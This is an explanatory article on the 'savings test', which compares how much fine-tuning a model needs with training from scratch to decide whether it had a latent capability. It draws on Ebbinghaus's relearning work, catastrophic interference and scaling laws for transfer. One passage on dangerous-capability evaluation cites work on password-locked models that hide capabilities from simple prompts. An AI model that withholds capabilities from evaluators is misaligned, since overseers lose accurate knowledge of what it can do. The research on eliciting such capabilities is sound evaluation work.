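# Fine-tuning savings relative to training from scratch as a test of latent capability

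## What the savings test says and why it was proposed

The savings test is a way to decide whether an AI model already had a capability before it was trained to show it. The test compares how much further training the existing model needs to do the task well with how much training a new model needs to reach the same level. If the existing model needs far less, the capability counts as latent, meaning that the model had it but did not show it when simply asked. The question comes up mostly for large language models, which learn from huge bodies of text and can often do things that nobody meant to teach them.

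*Thoughts on the nature of capability elicitation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small experiment that gives a simple example. Its author showed tweets to GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial OpenAI model, and told it only to evaluate the text and output its evaluation. The author wanted the model to label each tweet's mood as positive or negative, but the prompt didn't ask for this and the model didn't do it. After fine-tuning on 256 labeled tweets, the model sorted new tweets by mood under a similarly vague prompt. It could also sort French versions, though every training example was in English.

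Fine-tuning on those 256 tweets mostly revealed a skill that GPT-4o-mini already had. The model can classify sentiment without any extra training when prompted in plain words, so the tweets mostly served to specify which task the author had in mind. The author also judged the dataset "wildly insufficient" for training a network from random weights.

Usually no such check is available. *LIMO* (2025) reports that 817 training examples, about 1% of the data earlier fine-tuned models had used, brought a language model to 57.1% on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, and 94.8% on the MATH benchmark. The paper's explanation is that the pre-trained model already had the mathematical knowledge and the examples elicited it. That may be right, but the two scores don't show whether the 817 detailed solutions taught the model something new.

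### Pre-training, fine-tuning and loss

A language model is a network with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the weights so as to push down the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use the standard definition, in which the loss on one example is

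$$\ell = -\log p(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{input})$$

With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit, and one that gives it 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits.

Pre-training is the first and longest round of training, which starts from random weights and uses broad data. Fine-tuning continues the training on data for a particular task, and normally uses far less data. Training compute is the amount of calculation a round of training takes. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed published techniques and found that fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute behind GPT-4. One percent of that is $500,000,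 and 0.01% is $5,000.

### Why evaluators want to know

AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, but Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that simple prompts often fail to bring out everything a model can do. Fine-tuning the model on the task is a more robust test. Before fine-tuning, a model with a hidden skill can have the same score as a model without it. Donoway and colleagues explain that this difference matters because someone with few resources may be able to unlock a latent capability with a little data and compute, whereas having to teach the model a new capability is a higher and more predictable barrier.

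Because few organizations can afford to pre-train a leading model but many can afford to fine-tune one, Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, in which protective measures start at capability levels below those known to be hazardous. The LessWrong author worries that if results depend on details such as how the training examples are formatted, some of the many small groups experimenting at random may find a better fine-tuning method than the evaluators used.

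### The trivialization objection

So evaluators fine-tune the model, and sometimes it then succeeds. Unless they limit the fine-tuning in some way, they can't conclude anything from that success about what the model was like before.

The trivialization objection is that if "can do it after fine-tuning" meant "could do it all along", almost any large enough network would have almost every capability, and the word "capability" would no longer distinguish one model from another. For example, a network with random weights can do nothing useful, but it plays chess after training on enough chess games. Under that definition, it would have been able to play chess all along, and by the same reasoning it could also translate Finnish and write software.

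The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, argue that tuning an existing model differs only in degree from training a new one that starts from the old weights. It therefore does not help to reply that training from random weights isn't really fine-tuning. Harding and Sharadin also count the fine-tuned model as a different model from the original, so its success is at most indirect evidence about the original.

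One solution is to exclude training altogether. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as latent if prompting or steering (altering the model's internal activity while it runs) can elicit it, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. This definition is clear, but the result depends on the skill of whoever writes the prompts. A capability that no known prompt elicits but that ten training examples bring out would count as absent, just like one that takes ten million.

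The alternative is to allow only a small amount of fine-tuning. An early version of this appears in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's code-writing model Codex. It counts a model as capable of a task if someone can get the model to do it by fine-tuning on much less data than pre-training used, though the definition also allows other methods. The definition refers to techniques that harness latent capabilities "rather than adding new capabilities", but a test is still needed to tell the two apart. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that the definition has various problems, but says it lacks the space to list them.

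Harding and Sharadin propose a similar test based on compute. If a model learns to do something with very little compute relative to its original training, they take this as some evidence that it already had the ability. They suggest the size of the fine-tuning budget as a natural proxy for how hard the ability is to elicit. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) applies the same reasoning when it treats the revival of a seemingly lost capability after a small amount of further training as a sign that the capability had survived. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* similarly treats eliciting a behavior as far more efficient than teaching one, but admits that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

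### The savings ratio

Whether a model needed only a little fine-tuning depends on what the amount is compared with. Pre-training is a poor baseline because it produced everything the model knows, not just the capability being tested. For example, a pre-trained model can learn to answer every question with the word "yes" from a couple of dozen examples, a tiny fraction of its pre-training data. A network with random weights would learn this about as fast. Few examples are needed because the task is easy, so the small number is not evidence of what the model knew before fine-tuning.

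The savings test therefore uses a different yardstick, the cost of the same task for a model without the head start. Fix a task and a target score. Let $C_{ft}$ be the cost of fine-tuning the tested model until it reaches the target score, and let $C_{new}$ be the cost of bringing the comparison model to that score. The savings ratio is

$$S = \frac{C_{new}}{C_{ft}}$$

and the capability counts as latent if $S$ passes some threshold. An equivalent score gives the share of the cost that the head start saves:

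$$1 - \frac{C_{ft}}{C_{new}} = 1 - \frac{1}{S}$$

The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus scored human relearning in this second way in the nineteenth century.

If the tested model needs 400 examples and the comparison model needs 100,000, the ratio is 250 and the score is 0.996. For the "yes" task, both might need 20 examples, which gives a ratio of 1 and a score of 0. A ratio below 1 gives a negative score and means the earlier training made the task harder to learn. The ratio is easier to read for large savings, since ratios of 10, 100 and 1,000 correspond to scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999.

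This resolves the objection for the random network. Compared with another random network of the same kind, it has a ratio of about 1 on every task, so it doesn't count as having a latent capability for chess or Finnish. It is less clear whether the test resolves the objection for models that do have a head start, because the head start may be something other than the capability itself.

Marosi and Antal (2026) use the inverse of the savings ratio in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* to study how much protection a developer gets from withholding the training data for a skill. They trained models on chess games but left out the part of the training signal that rewards correct replies to check. They then restored that signal and counted the tokens each model needed to reach a fixed level of skill, as a share of the tokens a same-size model needed from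 random weights. From the best checkpoint (saved state) of each run, the share was at most 0.10% to 0.78%, which corresponds to savings ratios of at least about 130 to 1,000. They repeated the test for country capitals with two 7-billion-parameter models of web text, whose final checkpoints needed 1.8% and 1.1%, or ratios of about 56 and 91.

### What the formula leaves open

Getting a number from the savings test requires choosing a unit for measuring training, a target score, a comparison model, a training budget and a threshold, and each choice affects the result.

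The size of the saving depends on which training is counted and in what unit. The chess figures above count only the tokens that came after the signal returned. Just before that point, each model went through 50 training steps without the signal to restore the internal state of the optimizer (the routine that adjusts the weights). Including those steps raises the figure to between 3.1% and 7.5% and lowers the ratio to roughly 13 to 32. The saving shrinks by about an order of magnitude, although the models and the skill are the same. Counting steps instead of tokens can also make a large difference. When Marosi and Antal cut the batch size (the amount of data per step) to a quarter, the longer runs needed 1.1 to 1.65 times the tokens but 4.3 to 6.6 times the steps.

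Researchers have also proposed units that depend less on such bookkeeping, or not at all. Donoway and colleagues count the bits of generalizable information that a model absorbs from its fine-tuning data, a measure they call excess description length. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, use the length of the shortest program that reaches the target score, once without access to the pre-trained model and once with it. They subtract the second length from the first, whereas the savings test uses a ratio, and call the difference the information that the model contains about the task. A program can include training examples, altered weights or a prompt, so program length puts all of these on one scale.

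The choice of target score can also change the test's result. In another experiment, Marosi and Antal trained a 7-billion-parameter model with only 3% of the usual documents about the programming language Rust. When they restored the full data, the model closed half of its gap in predicting Rust terms with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed from random weights to reach the same accuracy, a ratio of about 48. Its ability to write Rust that compiles recovered more slowly. At first, 18% of its attempts compiled, against 45% for the unfiltered model, and it still trailed, at 37% against 41%, after further training equal to 13% of its training tokens. An evaluator would therefore report a very large saving if the target were half the vocabulary gap, but would have to keep training the model if the target were full parity in working code.

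The obvious comparison is a from-scratch model, which starts from random weights and trains only for the target task. For language tasks, this comparison favors the tested model, because a from-scratch model has to learn some English before it can judge a tweet, and all of that learning counts toward the tested model's savings. A filtered-data model, which has the same pre-training minus the material on the target capability, is a much stricter comparison, but pre-training it costs money.

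The budget covers how long the experimenter trains each model and how hard they look for a good method. In the tweet experiment, the author labeled the same 256 tweets in four ways. All four versions worked on French, but only the two natural labelings (0 and 1, or the words "Negative" and "Positive") ever produced a model that could follow an instruction to give the opposite answer. If the target score includes that instruction, the resources needed for fine-tuning depend on a choice of labels that has nothing to do with what the model knew. Any measurement of the resources needed gives only an upper bound on the minimum. Since this holds for both $C_{ft}$ and $C_{new}$, the ratio can be off in either direction. Some runs never reach the target, which leaves a lower bound on the resources needed and no ratio. This happened with Marosi and Antal's 7-billion-parameter models on capitals, from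 all three earlier checkpoints they tried.

Nobody has derived the threshold. Vergara-Browne and colleagues face the same problem in their framework. They see no principled way to pick a single budget and score, so they plot the whole trade-off between the two. An evaluator worried about misuse can't settle the matter by picking a high ratio either, because an attacker pays $C_{ft}$. If a task would cost $10 billion from scratch, an attacker still pays $10 million at a ratio of 1,000. If a task costs $500 from scratch, a ratio of 2 lowers the cost to $250, which almost anyone could afford, but the model has added little to what people could already do without it.

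## Relearning in people and in early neural networks

Hermann Ebbinghaus devised the savings score to measure memories he could no longer recall. In *Memory* (1885), he reasoned that learning a list leaves behind "hidden but yet existent dispositions", which should make the list easier to relearn. The effort saved would then show how much remained. MacLeod, in *The Six R’s of Remembering* (2013), calls this the first implicit measure of memory, since it works even when the learner isn't aware of remembering anything. An evaluator has much the same problem when a model fails a task it is simply asked to do but may still have the capability.

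### Ebbinghaus's experiment

Ebbinghaus tested only himself. He learned lists of 13 nonsense syllables, because the poems he had tried first varied too much in the meanings they called up. In a typical test he went over each of eight lists until he could recite it twice without a mistake. After a delay of between about 20 minutes and 31 days, he relearned the lists to the same standard and compared the times. If the first learning took $L$ seconds and the relearning after a delay $t$ took $L_t$, the savings are

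$$Q(t)=\frac{L-L_t}{L}$$

This equals $1 - C_{ft}/C_{new}$, where $C_{new}$ is the learner's own first learning. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, describe a list that takes 25 repetitions to learn and 20 to relearn a day later. The savings are 5/25, or 20%, and the savings ratio is 25/20, or 1.25.

Murre and Dros also repeated the experiment. Dros, then 22, spent about 70 hours learning and relearning lists of Dutch-sounding nonsense syllables. The table shows his savings, rounded to whole percentages, beside those of Ebbinghaus and of Mack and Seitz, the two subjects of an earlier German replication.

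| Delay | Ebbinghaus | Mack | Seitz | Dros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58% | 54% | 44% | 47% |
| 1 hour | 44% | 43% | 33% | 37% |
| 9 hours | 36% | 29% | 27% | 28% |
| 1 day | 34% | 32% | 27% | 32% |
| 2 days | 28% | 37% | 29% | 23% |
| 6 days | 25% | 31% | 21% | 17% |
| 31 days | 21% | 26% | 20% | 4% |

All four people forgot a lot in the first few hours and much less after that. After a month, three of them still saved at least 20% of the original effort when relearning, while Dros saved only 4%. Murre and Dros describe the column containing that figure as based on time, but its figures match his repetition counts. Measured in seconds, he saved 9% after 31 days.

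Ebbinghaus's savings are small by the standards of AI experiments. His highest ratio was 2.4, while the chess models that Marosi and Antal retrained had ratios of at least about 130. His figures are still good evidence of memory, because little else could have made relearning nonsense syllables faster. Comparing each list with itself also cancels out its difficulty, since a hard list is slow to learn both times.

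### From effort saved to memory retained

It is tempting to read savings of 30% as meaning that 30% of the memory survived. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, show when this is correct. Suppose that memory strength grows at a constant rate $\nu$ during study, so that reaching the required standard takes a strength of $\nu L$. After a delay, a fraction $f(t)$ of that strength is left, and relearning has to make up the rest:

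$$\nu L = \nu L f(t) + \nu L_t$$

Dividing by $\nu L$ and rearranging gives $Q(t) = f(t)$. The savings then equal the fraction retained, regardless of how strong the memory was at first or what standard the learner had to reach.

The result assumes that the rate is constant, and Ebbinghaus's data fit that assumption well. In another experiment, he varied how many times he went over his lists on the first day, then learned them fully on the second. The time he needed on the second day fell from 1,270 seconds with no earlier repetitions to 454 seconds with 64, following close to a straight line. Murre and Chessa predicted that line from his other measurements, and their prediction accounted for 99.75% of the variance.

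If learning slows down as it goes on, savings differ from the share of knowledge retained. A learner whose error halves with every trial needs six trials to get from an error of 1 to 1/64. If the learner later forgets enough for the error to rise to 1/2, about half the knowledge is left, but relearning takes five trials, so the savings are only 17%. Similarly, a model that needs 90% less training than one trained from scratch doesn't necessarily have 90% of the capability.

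### Practice at learning

The first-learning baseline compares relearning with the same learner's first attempt, so it assumes that the learner hasn't otherwise changed in between. But people get better at learning lists with practice. Murre and Chessa report that the psychologist Thomas Nelson listed this among the reasons researchers gave up the savings method. Another was that scores are unreliable when the learner has to recite the list perfectly, though a lower standard such as 50% correct can fix this.

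Ebbinghaus practiced beforehand so that most of his general improvement would come before the experiment began. Dros did the same with 33 lists, but he then slowed down during the experiment. The time he needed to learn a new list rose by about 2.7 seconds per day, perhaps because of fatigue or interference from earlier lists. He had learned all the lists for the 31-day delay near the beginning, when he was fastest, so the comparison understated his savings. Correcting for the slowdown raises his savings at 31 days from 4% to about 14%.

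*Two case studies of very long-term retention* (Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues, 2021) includes a case that shows how to separate general practice from memory of particular material. In 1998 and 1999, the psychologist Denis Cousineau spent 74 one-hour sessions searching displays for unfamiliar shapes. When he tried again 22 years later, he started out about as fast as he had been in the twelfth session. He then trained on new shapes with the same structure and was better at these, too, than he had been when he first started. Maxcey and colleagues attribute his advantage on the new shapes to general learning of the task.

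He also remembered the old shapes. With them, the extra time he needed for each additional item on the screen was close to its final level from the original training, whereas with the new shapes he had to bring it down again through practice. The new shapes are an example of a never-learned baseline, which can be new material for the same learner, as here, or a separate group that never learned the material.

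### Savings without recall or recognition

In 1971, Nelson introduced an experiment that included a baseline of pairs people had never learned. *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures* (Groninger and Groninger, 1980) describes the method. People learn number-noun pairs and take a memory test weeks later. The experimenter leaves some of the forgotten pairs unchanged and shuffles the numbers and nouns of the others to make new pairs. Everyone then studies both kinds. Since the same person learns old and new pairs in the same session, from the same pool of numbers and nouns, neither practice nor familiarity with the words can explain an advantage for the old pairs.

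In 1978 Nelson found savings in relearning even for pairs that people had neither recalled nor recognized. Groninger and Groninger thought this result might be biased, because Nelson's subjects had first learned the pairs to a recall standard and he also measured savings by recall. Their way of studying therefore suited the savings test better than the recognition test. To favor recognition, Groninger and Groninger had 35 students learn 20 pairs to a recognition standard.

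The students returned after two, three or four weeks. Among the pairs they neither recalled nor recognized, after one more study trial they recalled 38.3% of the old pairs within eight seconds, compared with 25.3% of the shuffled ones. In a recognition test afterwards, they recognized 46.0% of the old pairs and 33.7% of the shuffled ones. When they had unlimited time to recall, the gap was smaller, at 38.3% against 31.3%, and only borderline significant.

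Part of the gap may come from slower learning of the shuffled pairs, if a leftover link from a number to its old noun interfered with learning the new one. That would make the size of the savings misleading, but something of the old pair would still have survived. Groninger and Groninger suggest that what survived may be a memory aid rather than a weak copy of the pair. A student who had linked 49 with "money" through the 1849 gold rush might not think of the gold rush when tested, but could remember it on seeing the pair again.

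Maxcey and colleagues also describe relearning after a much longer delay of 67 years. Richard Atkinson had learned lists of adjectives for an experiment in 1954. When he studied some of them again, he averaged 2.9 correct words in the parts that kept the original order and 1.6 in the parts with a scrambled order. He didn't realize that any of the words came from his dissertation. The result comes from one person tested on two days, and Maxcey and colleagues call it anecdotal.

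### Adoptees and their birth language

Studies of international adoptees compare adults relearning their first language with a separate group of people who never heard it. The studies don't use the adoptees' own childhood learning as the baseline because nobody timed it, and it would be hard to compare with an adult's relearning.

Pallier and colleagues (2003), in *Brain imaging of language plasticity in adopted adults*, tested Korean-born adults whom French families had adopted as children. The adoptees spoke fluent French and reported no conscious memory of Korean. They did no better on tests of their memory for Korean than French people who had never been exposed to it. According to The Conversation's *When adopted children forget their birth language*, they were adopted between the ages of three and nine, yet they couldn't pick out the Korean sentences from a set in several languages.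 Pallier and colleagues interpreted these results as a total loss of the first language.

Choi, Cutler and Broersma (2017) got a different result in *Early development of abstract language knowledge*. They retrained Korean adoptees in the Netherlands on Korean speech sounds, alongside Dutch people without that background. The adoptees' leftover knowledge helped them relearn to hear a distinction between sounds and to pronounce them. Native Korean listeners judged the recordings in random order, mixed with recordings of native speakers, which kept them from favoring the adoptees. Both Dutch-speaking groups still scored well below the native speakers, so the adoptees' head start did not amount to a hidden command of Korean pronunciation.

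The most obvious difference is that Choi, Cutler and Broersma retrained people, while the French tests measured what people could do without retraining. Nelson's work shows that retraining can be enough to reveal a measurable saving where the loss had seemed total. The studies also tested different abilities, and someone may have kept a sensitivity to a few speech sounds without being able to identify a sentence.

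A trace can sometimes be found without retraining, however. The Independent's *Unconscious languages* describes a brain-imaging study of Canadian girls aged nine to seventeen, including a group who had left China as infants and spoke only French. Scans taken while the girls listened to Mandarin showed that this group retained traces of the language. The French study tested adults who had spent longer away from their birth language, so age, elapsed time and the method of measurement could all have contributed to the different outcome.

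A separate comparison group also introduces differences between people. Adoptees may be more eager to learn their birth language, or may have come across it since adoption. They may also be better at hearing speech sounds in general. *Irreversible specialization for speech perception in early international adoptees* (2021) reports that, in every group of participants, people whose brains responded more strongly to sound contrasts in one language also tended to respond more strongly to contrasts in another, which gives some reason to take this last possibility seriously. A group with more such people would learn faster without remembering anything. Training both groups on a third language that neither had heard would help to check this.

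### A network that seemed to have forgotten

These problems are easier to avoid with a neural network, because a researcher can start again from the same design and control everything it learns. In the 1980s Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on addition problems containing a 1, such as 1 + 3, and then on problems containing a 2. Its score on the first set fell from 100% to 57% after one pass through the second set, and to 30% after two. They called this catastrophic interference.

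Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, used savings to test whether the 1's were really lost. They trained the same kind of network with 40 passes through the 1's and then 40 through the 2's, after which it got 12.5% of the 1's right. Then they trained it on the 1's again, mixed with 3's it had never seen. It got 86.3% of the 1's right after three passes and 97.5% after five.

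Retraining was much faster than first learning. After 15 passes of the original training, the average error on the 1's was still 0.144, while five passes of retraining brought it down to 0.11. The savings ratio is therefore above 3 when measured in passes through the 1's, though the network also got extra practice at addition from the 3's.

Over those same five passes, the network did about as well on the 3's, the never-learned baseline, as on the 1's, so memory of the 1's can't explain most of the early speed. It probably helped that the network had already learned to add other numbers and that its input code for a 3 overlapped with its code for a 2. The network did clearly better on the 1's only when measured over the first 25 passes. Hetherington and Seidenberg concluded from this gap that it hadn't completely unlearned the 1's. Researchers now make the same argument about language models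 that quickly relearn removed material.

In *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1993), Hetherington tried to reduce forgetting by first training networks on a large body of similar items, and he again measured the forgetting by savings. Fast relearning is weaker evidence of memory in such a network, because the network would probably learn new items of the same type quickly too.

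In the 1989 experiment, Hetherington and Seidenberg checked whether the 3's were harder to learn than the 1's by training a network on both sets from random weights. They found no significant difference. But the network in the main experiment had just spent 40 passes on the 2's, and that training might have prepared it better for the 1's than for the 3's. A stricter check would be to train a second network, a small version of a filtered-data model, on the 2's alone before giving it the 1's and 3's. If it also learned the 1's faster than the 3's, the gap in the main experiment would not be evidence that the first network had remembered the 1's.

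## Scaling laws for transfer: savings measured in training data

Hetherington and Seidenberg measured savings in one kind of small network. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) made a similar comparison with language models, and varied the models' size and the amount of training data to see how the savings changed. They measured how much less Python code a model needs if it has already been trained on a lot of English text. They found that this saving follows a simple formula as long as Python data is scarce. Researchers call this kind of formula, which relates a model's performance to its size, data or compute, a scaling law.

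### Three ways to learn Python

The researchers trained some transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on Python alone, starting from random weights. They trained a second group first on natural-language text, and a third first on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages, mainly C, Java, JavaScript and C++. They then trained both of these groups on Python. The text came from web pages, Wikipedia and books, and contained 24 billion characters. The Python came from public GitHub repositories and contained 22 billion characters, of which the researchers held back 3% for testing.

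They varied the model size and the amount of Python, each by a factor of about ten thousand. They trained each model until its loss on unseen Python reached its minimum. Stopping earlier would have wasted some of the data, and training longer would have made the model memorize its training examples and do worse on new ones.

This experiment measures training data by the number of characters in the dataset, regardless of how often the model reads them. If a model reads the same 300,000 characters five times, they still count as 300,000. A count of all the tokens processed, like the one Marosi and Antal used for chess, would include all five readings.

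### Effective data transferred

Suppose a pre-trained model reaches a certain loss after fine-tuning on $D_F$ characters of Python. A from-scratch model of the same size needs more Python to reach that loss, and the extra amount is the effective data transferred, $D_T$. The from-scratch model needs $D_F + D_T$ characters in total, so the savings ratio is

$$S = \frac{D_F + D_T}{D_F} = 1 + \frac{D_T}{D_F}$$

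Hernandez and colleagues call this ratio the effective data multiplier. They usually drop the 1, since $D_T$ is far larger than $D_F$ when Python is scarce. Their scaling law is

$$D_T = k \, D_F^{\alpha} \, N^{\beta}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters (weights), excluding the tables that encode tokens and their positions. The constant $k$ sets the overall scale, $\alpha$ describes how fast the transferred data grows with fine-tuning data, and $\beta$ how fast it grows with model size.

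| Pre-training data | $k$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half non-Python code | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

Since $\beta$ was the same for both kinds of pre-training, Hernandez and colleagues suspect that it depends only on the network design and the target data. They interpret $\alpha$ as a measure of how close the pre-training data is to the target, with smaller values meaning closer. If $\alpha$ were 0, pre-training would be worth a fixed amount of Python data, however much fine-tuning data the model got. If $\alpha$ were 1, pre-training would multiply the fine-tuning data by a constant factor. Both measured values of $\alpha$ are much closer to 0.

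For example, take a model with 40 million parameters that read only text and then gets 300,000 characters of Python:

$$D_T = 19{,}000 \times 300{,}000^{0.18} \times 40{,}000{,}000^{0.38} \approx 19{,}000 \times 9.7 \times 774 \approx 1.4 \times 10^8$$

By the formula, pre-training on text was equivalent to giving this model about 140 million characters of Python, or 475 times the amount it was fine-tuned on. The measured curve for a model of this size gives a multiplier of roughly 1,000. The formula covers models of very different sizes and can easily be off by a factor of two for any one of them, so its multipliers are only rough. With other programming languages in the pre-training mix, the formula gives about 1,800.

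### The saving is a curve

The multiplier changes a great deal with the amount of fine-tuning data and the size of the model. These are the values the formula gives:

| Parameters | Python characters for fine-tuning | Multiplier after text only | Multiplier after text and other code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 300,000 | 475 | 1,800 |
| 40 million | 3 million | 72 | 230 |
| 4 billion | 300,000 | 2,700 | 10,500 |

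Increasing the fine-tuning data tenfold cuts the text-only multiplier from 475 to 72. A model 100 times larger has a multiplier almost six times as high.

This complicates a test that compares a single ratio with a threshold. If the threshold were 100, the 40-million-parameter model would count as having a latent capability for Python when the target is the loss it reaches with 300,000 characters, but not when the target is the loss it reaches with 3 million, even though the model before fine-tuning is the same. A lower target loss takes more fine-tuning data, so each point on the curve corresponds to a different target loss, and an evaluator who reports a single ratio has chosen one target.

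The ratio becomes enormous at the other end of the curve, where fine-tuning data is scarce. Hernandez and colleagues extended their formula to a model the size of GPT-3 with a single character of fine-tuning data, and estimated that pre-training on text would be worth 370 million characters of Python, a ratio of 370 million. They call the estimate speculative because it goes two orders of magnitude beyond their largest models and five below their smallest datasets. But the ratio must be very large whenever the model nearly meets the target before any fine-tuning, because the denominator, the amount of fine-tuning data needed, is then close to zero.

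For models pretrained only on text, $\beta$ is about twice $\alpha$, so making the model ten times larger increases the transferred data about as much as using 100 times as much fine-tuning data.

### Where from-scratch models stop improving

With a small, fixed amount of Python, models trained from scratch stopped improving with size. Pre-trained models continued to improve, though more slowly than when Python was plentiful.

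This flat region explains why savings grow with model size. Making the model larger lowers its loss after fine-tuning but doesn't lower the loss of the from-scratch model, which therefore needs more Python to match it. All the text-only models were pre-trained on the same kind of text, so a large model's higher ratio reflects how much more it learned from that text.

It also means that what a from-scratch model needs to reach the target can be infinite when measured in compute but finite when measured in data. If the model has only 300,000 characters of Python, no amount of compute will bring it to the target, but 140 million more characters will.

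The savings in compute fade much sooner than the multipliers suggest as the amount of Python grows. Hernandez and colleagues left out the compute used for pre-training, as anyone who already has a pre-trained model would. With 300 million characters of Python, fine-tuning reached a lower loss than training from scratch for the same compute, and the difference widened with model size. With about 30 times as much Python, the best loss for a given amount of compute was similar for both. Fine-tuning still had a practical advantage, because a fine-tuned model stayed near the best loss for the compute used during most of its training, while a model trained from scratch did so only briefly.

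The number of passes through the data follows the same pattern. On the smallest dataset, of 100,000 tokens, fine-tuning needed two to five times fewer passes than training from scratch. On large datasets, both needed about the same number.

### Ossification

Sometimes pre-training made the final model worse. The smallest models, with about a million parameters, did better when trained from scratch once they had more than about 100 million characters of Python. Small pre-trained models couldn't match those trained from scratch even with 10 or 100 times the Python a model of their size needs to reach 99% of its best possible performance. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, as if pre-training had hardened the weights and they no longer adapted well to new data.

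When a model ossifies, $D_T$ is negative and the savings ratio is below 1. The scaling law can't produce a negative $D_T$ because it multiplies positive numbers, and the researchers plotted only the points where $D_T$ was above zero. They didn't check whether better training settings would let the small models recover. They thought large models might behave differently.

Later studies found related effects in larger models. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning a multilingual model on a single language with training a model on that language from random weights. With 2-billion-parameter models, fine-tuning was ahead at first, but training from scratch overtook it after 144 billion to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. They estimate that the compute needed to reach this crossover grows as model size to the power 1.65. Since compute per token grows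 in proportion to model size, the number of tokens grows as size to the power 0.65, so fine-tuning stays ahead for more tokens in larger models.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, measured the decline in learning ability more directly. They trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each. After every cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which wasn't among the eight, and recorded how quickly its loss fell. The earlier training helped the larger models learn Vietnamese at first, but every model eventually began to learn it more slowly. The slowdown was fairly small and began later in larger models, with the time of onset roughly proportional to model size to the power 0.83. Three of the smaller models also slowed down when they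 trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt changes of language can't be the only cause.

Extending this trend to a billion parameters puts the onset at about 1.8 trillion tokens. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) similarly reports that billion-parameter models did worse after fine-tuning if they had been pre-trained on more than 2 trillion tokens.

An evaluator who fine-tunes on a few thousand examples uses far less data than the 144 billion tokens at which training from scratch did better. But the overtraining result concerns ordinary fine-tuning, and many small models are now trained on trillions of tokens. A low savings ratio for such a model could mean either that it lacks the capability or that it has become harder to train.

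### Python hidden in the English text

Before any fine-tuning, the larger text-only models predicted Python about as well as models trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the pretraining text. A skeptic could say that the text-only models had already seen that much Python, since web pages contain code and perhaps 0.3% of the text was Python.

To check this, Hernandez and colleagues mixed another 0.3% of Python into the text. If hidden Python explained the whole effect, this would have doubled the effective amount, but the amount rose 4.5-fold. They concluded that most of the effect was transfer from text to Python.

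The result rules out the simplest version of the objection, in which a character of hidden Python is worth one character of Python training. But the added Python was worth about 3.5 times its size. If hidden Python is worth that much too, 0.09% Python in the original text would be enough to explain the models' performance. Most of the benefit would still come from the text making each character of Python more effective. The experiment can't show how well the models would have done if the original text had contained no Python, let alone whether Python would then have been latent in them.

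### Limits of the original measurement

The formula fits only in what Hernandez and colleagues call the low-data regime, where the model has no more than a tenth of the Python that would bring it to 99% of its best possible performance. With more data, the formula fits poorly, especially for models that had also been trained on other code. One reason is that models trained from scratch on large datasets of different sizes end up with almost the same loss, so a tiny difference in loss corresponds to a huge difference in data. The same problem would affect any savings test whose target score is close to the best the comparison model can do.

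The researchers took their training settings from earlier work that trained English language models from scratch. They tried a few other learning rates for fine-tuning and saw no improvement, but they didn't search thoroughly. On the smallest datasets, training ended before the learning rate had finished its initial rise. These factors could have raised or lowered the ratio.

"Scaling Laws for Transfer" tested only next-token prediction, with one target, Python, and one type of network. It therefore doesn't show whether the law would hold for models trained on labeled answers or by reinforcement learning. Its formula gives zero transferred data when there is no fine-tuning data, although the models could clearly predict some Python before fine-tuning, so the researchers used one character in place of zero. They also hoped to use $D_T$ to predict the loss itself, but couldn't find a formula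 that fit their from-scratch runs well enough.

### The transfer gap

Because Hernandez and colleagues didn't study how the amount of pre-training affects transfer, their law has no term for it. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, filled this gap using 15 checkpoints from the training of Pythia, an open language model, in its version with 2.8 billion parameters. He fine-tuned them on small samples of five datasets, in 750 runs altogether, and fitted a formula that other researchers had proposed for image models:

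$$L(p, f) = (A \, p^{-\alpha} + G) \, f^{-\beta} + E$$

$L$ is the loss on the new data, $p$ is the number of pre-training steps and $f$ is the amount of fine-tuning data. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are not the ones in the earlier law. $E$ is the loss that no amount of training can remove. As pre-training goes on, $A\,p^{-\alpha}$ shrinks toward zero, but $G$ stays constant. Barnett calls $G$ the transfer gap, and it represents what fine-tuning would still have to do after unlimited pre-training.

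The last column of the table shows how much of the gap is left after 1,000 units of fine-tuning data, calculated as $G f^{-\beta}$.

| Fine-tuning data | $G$ | $\beta$ | $E$ | Gap left at $f = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional encyclopedia | 2.570 | 0.123 | 0.538 | 1.10 |
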